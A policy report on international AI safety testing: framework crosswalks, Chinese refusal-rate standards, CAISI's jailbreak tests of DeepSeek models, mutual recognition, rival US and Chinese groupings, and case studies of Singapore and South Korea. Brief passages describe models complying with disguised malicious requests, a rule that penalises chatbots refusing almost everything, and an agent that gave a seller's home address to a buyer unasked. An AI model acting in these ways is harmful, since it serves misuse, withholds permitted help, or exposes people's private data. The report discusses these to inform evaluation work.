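A crosswalk lets a company reuse evidence when two frameworks describe similar practices in different words. Singapore and the United States published one in October 2023. It links AI Verify, Singapore's framework and software for testing AI, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that groups a company's tasks under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

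Both frameworks call for fairness, for example. Suppose a company sells software for shortlisting job applicants. Under AI Verify, the company should choose a suitable definition of fairness and record its reasons, and AI Verify's software can then calculate the result. If the product shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%), it shortlists women at 0.8 times the rate of men.

Under the corresponding American item, Measure 2.11, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The company can see from a crosswalk entry pairing the two requirements that its file for Singapore, with the definition, the reasons and the ratio of 0.8, is also relevant evidence for the American framework. The company doesn't have to run a second test just because the headings differ.

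The crosswalk doesn't establish that 0.8 is acceptable. Neither framework sets a general pass mark, and an American employer could still face questions under employment law. Two requirements in the same row may also not be equally demanding. For example, a written explanation might satisfy one framework, while the other requires a calculation.

EN 18286 applies the same technique to legal duties. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* tells companies that have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 that they can map their existing management system to their duties under the AI Act. A Japanese or Singaporean company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't have to start again, but it still needs to fill the gaps, because only a standard cited in the Official Journal brings the presumption of conformity.

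### Chinese standards are more specific and partly overlap

China has set a numerical pass mark, which the Network has avoided doing. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The requirements support a system in which providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must assess their services and register them with the authorities.

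The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also keeps one set of questions that the service should refuse and another that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of the questions in the second. The 5% limit catches a chatbot that appears safe because it refuses almost everything.

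Much of the content would be familiar to the Network. The Chinese risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property, the last two of which the second joint exercise also tested. Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones also appears in the third exercise. The vocabulary of serious risks also overlaps. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants in a policy dialogue observed that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports appear in Chinese AI law.

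The documents conflict most sharply over political content. The first group of Chinese risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", including material that the state considers subversive. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, one of its tests measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. An answer about Taiwan could therefore pass a Chinese evaluation but fail an American one, and better statistics would not resolve the conflict because the two governments want opposite answers.

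The same evaluation shows that some conflicts are only apparent. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This result is compatible with the Chinese rule that a service must refuse 95% of dangerous questions, because a model can refuse a question in its ordinary form but answer it once someone disguises it. CAISI also ran downloaded models on its own computers, while the Chinese rules apply to a finished service with its filters. Chinese authorities publish lists of registered services but not their test scores, so outsiders can't compare the results directly. But a third government with enough computing power could download an open-weight DeepSeek model and run both kinds of test on it.

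### Chinese offers to cooperate, and the contacts that already exist

China also promotes common testing through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Nearly every state belongs to it, including India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, none of which is in the Network. The ITU's Study Group 21 works on AI benchmarks, and a workshop in Geneva on 8 July 2026 built on that work.

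At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry think tank behind the Fangsheng testing platform, launched an initiative calling on organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks. Tanner and colleagues report no list of participants, rules for using the pooled material or promise to accept one another's results, so the initiative is best read as an invitation. It could still appeal to a government with few testers and no place in the Network, especially if it comes with free test items and computing power.

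In principle, a middle power could use both the Chinese resources and the Network's guide, since neither forbids using the other. Benchmark results in a common format would be useful to everyone. It is less clear whether outsiders would get any control over the design. If the academy chose the items and the scoring, its partners would only supply translations and local examples, much as some members did in the Network's joint tests.

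American and Chinese experts already talk about testing, though mostly outside government. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out shared research priorities that include checking whether a system works as specified and monitoring it after release. The planning committee included researchers from Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator helped coordinate the writing. This is close to the brokerage that Tran describes, since Singapore provided a setting where both sides could agree on a text. But the text concerns research, and neither government has to change its tests because of it.

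Experts have found some common ground even on military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, presents the outcome of nearly two years of unofficial dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts on how to test weapons and related systems. Such contacts suggest that the technical language of testing isn't the main obstacle to agreement. Agreement on AI agents may be harder. Participants in the dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents, which are also the subject of the Network's next guidance.

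### What mutual recognition would need

No government appears to have signed an agreement to accept another's AI safety test results. The closest arrangement is inside the EU, where an AI Act certificate from an approved body in one member state is valid in all of them. CEN and CENELEC describe the aim as "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". Recognition works there because the members share a law, a court and a regulator for the most advanced models.

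Independent states have managed something similar for the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement began with a handful of Western countries and now has about thirty members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, but not China. A manufacturer sends its product to a licensed laboratory, which tests it against common criteria. A national body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate, which the other members recognise. Members check one another's national bodies before trusting them. Some members issue no certificates and only accept those of others, which is useful for a state that can't afford its own laboratories.

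AI testing has only some of the necessary parts.

| What recognition needs | Common Criteria | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common standard | One set of criteria, also published by ISO and the IEC | Voluntary guidance on automated capability tests |
| Agreed requirements for passing | Set out for the product and level of testing | None shared across the Network |
| Approved laboratories | Licensed and supervised nationally | Mostly proposals |
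| Checks between countries | Members assess one another's national bodies | No such procedure in the Network |
| A stable product | The certificate names a version | Models, settings and hosting can change within weeks |

Some work on the missing parts has begun. In October 2024, SC 42 backed a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, which covers certificates and the bodies that issue them (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's national accreditation service certify companies that test AI. If other countries did the same, each would at least know that the others' testers had passed an independent check.

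The history of the Common Criteria also suggests a limit to mutual recognition. Members once recognised each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. In 2014 they reduced this to the second level, except for types of product for which they had jointly written detailed requirements. They also kept the right to make exceptions for systems that handle classified information. States that trusted one another enough to accept each other's certificates for ordinary products still wanted to judge the most sensitive ones themselves, and they would probably do the same with AI testing.

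Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in a foreign country to certify systems for the European market if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. South Korea or Singapore could seek such an agreement without waiting for the whole Network.

For many products they may not need one. The AI Act lets providers of most kinds of high-risk software, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance without an outside certifier. A company in Seoul can follow the European standards, do the required tests at home and declare that its product complies. The company must adopt Europe's rules, and European authorities can still inspect the product, but the company doesn't have to pay a European laboratory to repeat the tests.

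## Which states have joined which American, Chinese and shared bodies

Membership lists are the easiest evidence to check of where a government stands between Washington and Beijing, but they are weak evidence because signing can require almost nothing of a state. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the United States and China each launched an AI grouping, and both grew quickly. Neither exists mainly to test AI, so membership is better evidence of a government's political relationships than of whose test results it would trust.

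### Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains on which AI depends. It covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

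Pax Silica had fourteen members by early May 2026. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* adds Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates to the earlier members. Ten more joined around a second summit on 25 and 26 June: the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the new total at 24, while ITIF counts 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although Taiwan only endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

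The declaration is non-binding. In the copy published by the Lithuanian government, the signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security and prosperity, but AI evaluation isn't among the subjects that ITIF lists. The initiative does involve checks on supply chains and chip use. In July the State Department offered funding for a platform to certify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The UAE has proposed a system for tracking where American AI chips are and who uses them. Both systems would help suppliers trust their customers, but neither would show whether a model is safe.

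In November 2026, ten of the signatories also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). If those groups later came to treat details of models or their weaknesses as sensitive technology, they could affect what a safety institute may share with a non-signatory.

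The June summit also produced a looser text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The United States and 34 others signed it. They "support" regulation that favours innovation, "plan" to cooperate on supply chains and "seek" to encourage private investment, but none of these verbs creates a duty. The only mention of testing is in a passage about letting companies "test, deploy, and scale" their systems. The signatories also want to advance "trusted AI models", both open and closed, but don't specify who would decide which models deserve trust.

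The published text of the Pax Silica Summit joint statement does not list its signatories. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the three Gulf states signed, and that Bahrain had not joined Pax Silica. The article also says Pax Silica itself has 35 members, which confuses the statement's signatories with the group's members.

Ten new partners joined Pax Silica at the summit while the American order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. The order had made no exception for the fourteen earlier signatories. Participants in a dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues observed that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Neither the declaration nor the opportunity statement appears to guarantee that access.

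### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the Washington summit, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

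Xinhua names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders, besides China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states in total. Neither account lists most of those African and Asian founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a repost of an official notice, lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They would bring the total to 37.

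WAICO is formally a more serious undertaking than either American text, because its members have agreed to create an organisation. Their obligations to it are much less clear. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), points out that little is known about how it will work or who will fund it. The concrete promises so far have come from China. President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union, and a weather-warning system that uses AI.

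None of this is a testing regime. Blablová raises the possibility that WAICO could encourage more rigorous safety tests of Chinese models, some of which are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that several people at the Shanghai conference that accompanied the launch brought up, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Speakers at one session argued that countries could recognise each other's tests and share test suites while keeping different laws. These were conversations, though, and Graylin was still waiting for WAICO's first substantive work programme.

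### Eighteen middle powers on four lists

The table covers the eighteen states this report counts as middle powers, the EU, and Kazakhstan for comparison. It leaves out the AI opportunity statement because the text doesn't identify its signatories. The Pax Silica column is based on the 24 signatories at the end of June 2026, and the dates show when each state signed or first appeared on an official list. The other columns are current to 16 November for the San Francisco Declaration, 31 July for WAICO and July for the Network.

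| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | Not named | Yes |
| France | Through the EU | No | Not named | Yes |
| Germany | Yes (June 2026) | No | Not named | Through the EU |
| India | Yes (by May 2026) | Yes | Not named | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | Yes (16 July) | No |
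| Israel | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | No |
| Japan | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | Not named | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Not named | No |
| Singapore | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Spain | Through the EU | No | Not named | Through the EU |
| Sweden | Yes (by May 2026) | No | Not named | Through the EU |
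| Thailand | No | No | Not named | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes (by May 2026) | Yes | Not named | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes (Dec 2025) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | Yes (31 July) | No |
| European Union | Yes (June 2026) | No | Not named | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes (June 2026) | No | Yes (16 July) | No |

"Not named" does not rule out membership as "no" does. Graylin and colleagues found no major Western democracy among WAICO's founders, so for Canada or Germany "not named" almost certainly means "no". It may not for Kenya, Saudi Arabia or Thailand, because so many African and Asian founders are unidentified. Identifying the unnamed 25th signatory of Pax Silica could also change one entry in that column.

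Ten of the eighteen states have signed Pax Silica in their own name. The European Commission's signature on behalf of the EU, announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), covers France and Spain. France at first opposed joining, according to Brookings. Only Indonesia and Vietnam have definitely signed up to WAICO, and none of the eighteen is known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Saudi Arabia and Thailand appear on none of the four lists, while Canada and Kenya appear only on the Network's.

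The Network column doesn't closely follow the apparent lopsided split in Washington's favour. India, Israel and the UAE have signed both American declarations but are outside the Network, while Canada and Kenya are in the Network but outside Pax Silica. Whether a government joins an American economic grouping is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes part in joint testing. Reluctance to join bodies in which the United States has a large role can't by itself explain India's absence from the Network.

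The lists also miss ties below the level of governments. Singapore helped American and Chinese researchers write a common research agenda in the *Singapore Consensus*, and it is the only state that all four accounts in Haacke's comparison classify as a hedger. Its signatures alone would suggest a committed American partner, because it is on both American lists and not among the named WAICO signatories.

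### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both the American grouping, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO. It became a Pax Silica partner at the summit of 25 and 26 June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Between those dates, it also joined the new AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political leaders and company executives launched by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

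Kazakhstan might want all three for obvious reasons. It has minerals that the American initiative aims to secure, and it shares a long border with China. WAICO offers training, and Pax Silica offers at least the prospect of investment. Neither body's published terms required Kazakhstan to choose between them when it signed. Neither body asks its members to run tests, so the cost of testing drops out of the joining condition set out earlier, and Kazakhstan gains from joining both unless one power imposes a penalty larger than the benefit.

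That makes Kazakhstan's dual membership a weaker example of hedging than it first appears. Kazakhstan plainly had a choice, but there is no sign that it lost anything in July by adding the second signature, and neither sponsor has promised to replace what the other might withdraw. By the test set out earlier, its dual membership would count as a hedge if Washington objected and Kazakhstan stayed in both bodies.

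### The draft letter

Washington did draft an objection, in a State Department letter that Reuters reported on 14 August and Brookings describes in some detail. Under the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment that a state cannot combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but Brookings considers WAICO its immediate target and mentions Kazakhstan's dual membership in that context.

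The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine whether or when it would go out. The State Department declined to comment, and Brookings still described it as a draft in September. It is therefore evidence of what some American officials were considering, but it doesn't establish that any government received a warning or changed its plans because of one. It also doesn't show whether officials had objected before Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai, because it has no date.

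Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did the other nine partners that joined Pax Silica in June, so its absence probably wasn't a punishment aimed at Kazakhstan in particular. All ten signatories, including the United States, were among Pax Silica's first fourteen partners.

The draft letter's list of recipients matters even if nobody sent the letter. It was meant for all 35 signatories of the opportunity statement, including some, like Bahrain, that hadn't signed the declaration whose conditions the letter explained. A government could have signed a general text in favour of innovation in June and found in August that American officials wanted to discuss its other memberships.

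The other is how broadly "duplicative" could be read. Brookings argues that the wording could cover joint projects among middle powers that have nothing to do with Beijing. By the same logic, a shared testing programme run by Japan, South Korea and the EU might count as a duplicate of American work. The Network itself seems unlikely to count, since the United States belongs to it, but a new body that tested American models without American participation might. The draft doesn't define the term, and the declaration has no legal force, so Washington could enforce it only through things it controls separately, such as chips, funding and access to models.

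### Forums where both powers sit

The broadest shared forum is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states had a seat, as did companies, researchers and civil society. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Tanner and colleagues report no commitment to common testing from the session, and several participants in their own dialogue found the discussion abstract.

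The Geneva meeting did add a common body of evidence, the first report of a 40-member scientific panel. The report found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before they release a system. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The American representative, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. The panel's findings may be useful to a hedging state because a government can cite them whichever power it is closer to, but they don't oblige it to run or accept a test.

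The dialogue may not last long enough to go further. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has three years.

The United States and China also both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), along with Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. China hosted APEC's digital meetings in July 2026. Before the meetings, Tanner and colleagues listed the expected outcomes as a ministerial statement and initiatives on AI development and data. They did not list an agreement on testing. APEC would suit such an agreement fairly well, since its members include states on the American list, states on the Chinese list and states on neither.

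### Optics, or a voice for poorer states

Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise described WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. They said it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. The last point is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's report of ten African founders, unless the speakers meant that few African leaders attended in person. The charge of vagueness is stronger, and it also applies to Pax Silica, on the American side. Several participants questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public framework or roadmap, and Bean reports that critics call it unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent for leaving out Canada and Mexico.

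China argues that WAICO would widen access to AI. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to the German broadcaster DW, and warned of new historical injustices if developing countries were left behind. Blablová thinks Washington's abrupt changes of policy on access to models have made the offer more attractive, because they could make China look like the more predictable partner. That advantage may not last, since Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was itself considering export restrictions on its most advanced models. Governments can also download Chinese open-weight models without joining WAICO.

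The membership figures give some support to the argument about poorer states. Pax Silica had no African signatory in June, and the Network has one African member, Kenya. WAICO has thirteen African members if the July additions are included, more than a third of its total. In the UN's consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A state with no trained evaluators and little computing power has reason to want both before it debates how to report test results. The UN panel's report put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%.

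But joining a body does not guarantee influence over its work, as Kenya's role in the joint tests showed. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, expects WAICO to work mainly by training officials, building networks and setting technical standards, until Chinese approaches seem normal and members promote them in other forums. If he is right, WAICO could influence testing without publishing a test. For example, an official who learned to evaluate chatbots on a Chinese course might well adopt the Chinese list of risks, including its political ones.

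Graylin takes the suspicion seriously but still favours engagement. He thinks Beijing intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that in substance it complements the UN, because both aim to provide training and computing power. He suggests that outside states could become observers and take part in any work on evaluation standards. An application from a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, would be much more informative than another founding signature, because it would probably hurt the applicant politically in Washington. It would also let outsiders see whether WAICO's smaller members can change a Chinese proposal.

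## Case studies: Singapore, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have all signed Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, and none is a known member of WAICO, but their approaches to testing have much less in common. Singapore helps lead the Network's joint tests. South Korea belongs to the Network and has a law that puts safety duties on the largest models. India set up a safety institute outside the Network, and the UAE has concentrated on chips and data centres.

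The case studies should therefore compare what each state depends on the two powers for, who tests AI there and by whose methods, and what its agreements commit it to. A policy counts as hedging only if the government had a real alternative, gives something up for the policy, and is protected by it when another commitment fails.

### Singapore tests with the West and talks to Beijing

Singapore relies heavily on American AI companies. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that more than 1,500 officers at the Government Technology Agency use Anthropic's coding tool to build and maintain public services. By Anthropic's own count, Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in Claude use per person. OpenAI has promised more than S$300 million for the country's AI industry, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore's embodied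 AI capabilities*.

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. This may make the company more willing to listen to Singapore, but it also gives the state a financial interest in a developer whose models its AI safety institute may test.

Singapore also uses Chinese technology. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model, SEA-LION, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Earlier versions used American open-weight models from Meta and Google.

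Singapore's safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that promotes and regulates the digital economy, according to Singapore AISI. The institute had a lead role in all three of the Network's joint tests, and it mostly uses methods developed in Singapore.

In October 2026 IMDA added a guide for testing AI agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Evaluators should examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. The agency's chief executive mentioned an agent that handled an online sale, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A test that only checked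 whether the sale went through would have missed this. Since the Network plans its own guidance on agents, Singapore will probably enter that discussion with a text ready. Mattli and Büthe found this kind of early preparation useful in standards bodies.

A programme launched on the same day accredits private companies to test AI applications. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each passed technical, operational and financial checks. The accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing. The scheme helps businesses in Singapore find a competent tester. Mutual recognition needs approved testers, among other things, but the scheme includes no promise by a foreign regulator to accept their reports.

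### Singapore's agreements stop short of access

Singapore's formal partners in testing are mostly Western. In November 2024 it signed an agreement with the UK. *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), links the agreement to the Network's work on research, standards and testing. The same month, Singapore made an arrangement with the EU that was also meant to support the Network, according to GovInsider's *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety*. South Korea and Singapore adopted a memorandum on digital cooperation in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert classes the memorandum under design and testing standards and reports that the two countries agreed in July 2026 to set up a joint body to carry it out.

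Singapore then signed agreements with companies. On 12 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with Microsoft to exchange best practices and governance frameworks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October it signed another with Anthropic, which promises technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models. Despite its standing in shared testing, Singapore gets no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models, according to the company's head of policy for the region. Any organisation can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work.

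These agreements diversify Singapore's ties across the United States, its companies and its allies. None passes the test for hedging, because they would give little help if Washington told those companies to stop serving foreigners.

### Singapore's dealings with China

Singapore holds separate talks with China on AI. On 18 November 2026 IMDA met China's internet regulator in Beijing for a conference on AI governance. They discussed policy standards, safety and risk, and international cooperation, and agreed to deepen their work together, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026). The one-paragraph notice mentions no joint test or exchange of results. Four days later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told a Chinese vice premier that Singapore looked forward to closer cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen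 AI, green development cooperation* (2026).

In November, Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American text on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration didn't stop it from discussing AI safety with a Chinese regulator at the Beijing meeting, but it is harder to tell whether the declaration limits what the two sides can show each other.

Singapore has handled the rival groupings in a similar way. When it attended the first Pax Silica summit, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that Singapore cooperates with international partners "on the basis of mutual benefit". In another reply in September 2026, MDDI (2026) confirmed that China's WAICO had also invited Singapore. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China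 and others. The government gave this answer less than a month after Reuters reported the American draft letter against "duplicative initiatives".

Singapore has not answered its invitation to join WAICO, which is the closest it comes to the ambiguous signal that Lim and Cooper require. It could have pleased Washington by declining in public. But Singapore gives up very little by not answering, and there is no sign that it has lost any American goodwill. The case for calling it a hedger would be much stronger if it joined WAICO after a clear American objection.

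The Qwen-based version of SEA-LION is a better candidate for a hedge. AI Singapore chose Qwen freely, and the model would keep working if American companies withdrew their services. It is unclear what AI Singapore gave up, though, and it may simply have picked the model that handled the region's languages best. The choice protects the state whatever the motive, but Haacke's definition requires a purpose as well as an effect.

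### A convenor more than a broker

Tran calls Singapore's strategy "selective alignment" and says it suits the country because its strengths are in data governance, cybersecurity and standards, where a partnership can end without wasting a large investment. South Korea's strength is in chip factories, which take years to build and make it hard for the country to change partners. Tran adds that much of Southeast Asia's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres, so Singapore's domestic certificates and audits gain authority across the region.

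The first part of this argument fits the record of 2026 well. The claim about certificates is weaker, because handling a neighbour's data doesn't oblige that neighbour to accept a test report. Singapore's new accreditation scheme could help test that claim. If regulators in Jakarta or Bangkok began to accept reports from the five companies, that would provide the evidence Tran lacks.

Singapore's work in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could help AI safety testing converge. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 that drew heavily on Singapore's own framework, and its leaders backed a regional AI safety network in 2025, when Malaysia held the chair. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore will try to align the region's approaches to AI governance when it takes the chair in 2027. However, ASEAN governments disagree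 about the United States and China. Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos and Brunei have signed up to the China-led WAICO, the Philippines and Singapore have signed the US-led Pax Silica, and ASEAN has no common position on either.

Singapore's ministers have also proposed global arrangements. At a forum on China in September 2026, the minister Tan Kiat How called on governments to measure dangerous capabilities more consistently, agree when a result calls for extra safeguards, and tell each other about serious failures (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). They would not have to regulate in the same way. The second proposal is the most ambitious, since the Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results.

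Two days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards and perhaps an institution to set common technical standards. Singapore had also just joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of frontier models (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In October Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

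These proposals make Singapore an active convenor. Its best result so far is probably the *Singapore Consensus*. American and Chinese researchers worked on it together, and it then served as the basis for a ministerial meeting in Singapore, according to TechNode Global. To be a broker in Tran's stronger sense, Singapore would need each power to rely on its judgement of the other's systems, and neither does yet.

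### South Korea delays over chips

South Korea's semiconductor industry ties it to both China and the United States. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, according to Tran, and Samsung and SK Hynix run factories there. Those factories need American equipment, and the United States is also South Korea's treaty ally.

The brokerage paper's case for "delay and hedging" rests mainly on these factories. When Washington restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, Seoul negotiated exemptions. One, validated end-user status, let the two companies keep supplying their Chinese plants without a separate licence for each shipment. Tran describes the exemptions as real options, meaning they let the companies put off an expensive decision until they knew more.

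An example with invented numbers shows why the option to wait can be worth paying for. Suppose an investment in a Chinese factory gains 10 if Washington keeps allowing equipment in and loses 10 if it stops, and both outcomes are equally likely. Investing now has an expected value of zero. If an exemption lets the company wait a year at a cost of 1 and invest only if Washington still allows equipment in, waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

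Delay of this kind has a downside and limits a possible loss, so it meets two of the conditions for hedging. Whether Seoul had a choice is less clear, since Tran argues that siding firmly with either power would have brought severe retaliation from the other. A bigger problem is that Washington gave Seoul the time to wait and could take it away, so waiting offered poor protection against the United States. In 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' open-ended permission with effect from the end of the year, then gave them annual licences for 2026.

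### South Korea's safety law and its institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. It belongs to the Network, and in the third joint exercise it ran its own experiments on how a model's settings and size affect the results. Its published testing therefore uses methods it shares with Singapore, the UK and the other members.

Unlike Singapore, South Korea also has a general AI law. The AI Basic Act, which Tran calls the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of very large systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test or a pass mark. For high-impact uses such as hiring or medical devices, providers are expected to try to get their systems certified in advance, but certification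 isn't mandatory. The government planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

The duties for large systems apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of the threshold. The duties therefore fall mainly on the biggest developers, most of them foreign, while a typical national model falls below the threshold.

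The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to be evaluated under EU rules but would fall below South Korea's threshold. The EU and South Korea could therefore use identical test items and still disagree about which models to test. This difference is unrelated to the rivalry between the United States and China, and the Network's guidance doesn't address it.

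### The national models and Pax Silica

South Korea's national model programme is a more convincing hedge than its chip diplomacy. The government supports competing groups of Korean companies that build their own foundation models. According to ministry figures cited by Brookings, the research organisation Epoch AI lists eight South Korean models among the notable models of 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models were added to the list in the first half of 2026.

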